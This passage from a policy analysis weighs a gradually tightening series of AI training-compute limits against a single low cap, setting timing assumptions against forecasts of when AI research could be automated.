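Supporters of a series have to assume that the models it allows in its early years are not dangerous. If the limit starts at 10^27 FLOP and each cut is tenfold, it takes almost six years to make legal models as weak as a low cap would make them immediately. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts of when AI research will be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. A series that began in 2027 would finish at the late end of that range. If the earliest forecast were right, developers could automate their research after a single cut, when the largest legal run would still be equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods available at the start. The speed-up that Amodei reported in 2026 makes the earlier dates look more plausible.

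People who want a single low cap have to assume instead that leaders will become convinced of the danger while there is still time to act. If that takes until 2031, a series of cuts that began in 2027 would have done far more good than waiting four years for a low cap. Supporters of a low cap also have to assume that inspectors can start almost immediately and that the cap can hold for a long time, possibly decades. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, a low cap now would sacrifice many useful models for little extra safety.

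The parties could shorten the series by starting lower. If they started at 10^25 FLOP and cut the limit tenfold each year, legal models would come down to the low cap's level in about two years instead of six. But developers had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so the first limit would forbid new models trained with as much compute as some existing ones, and the first step would no longer be small.
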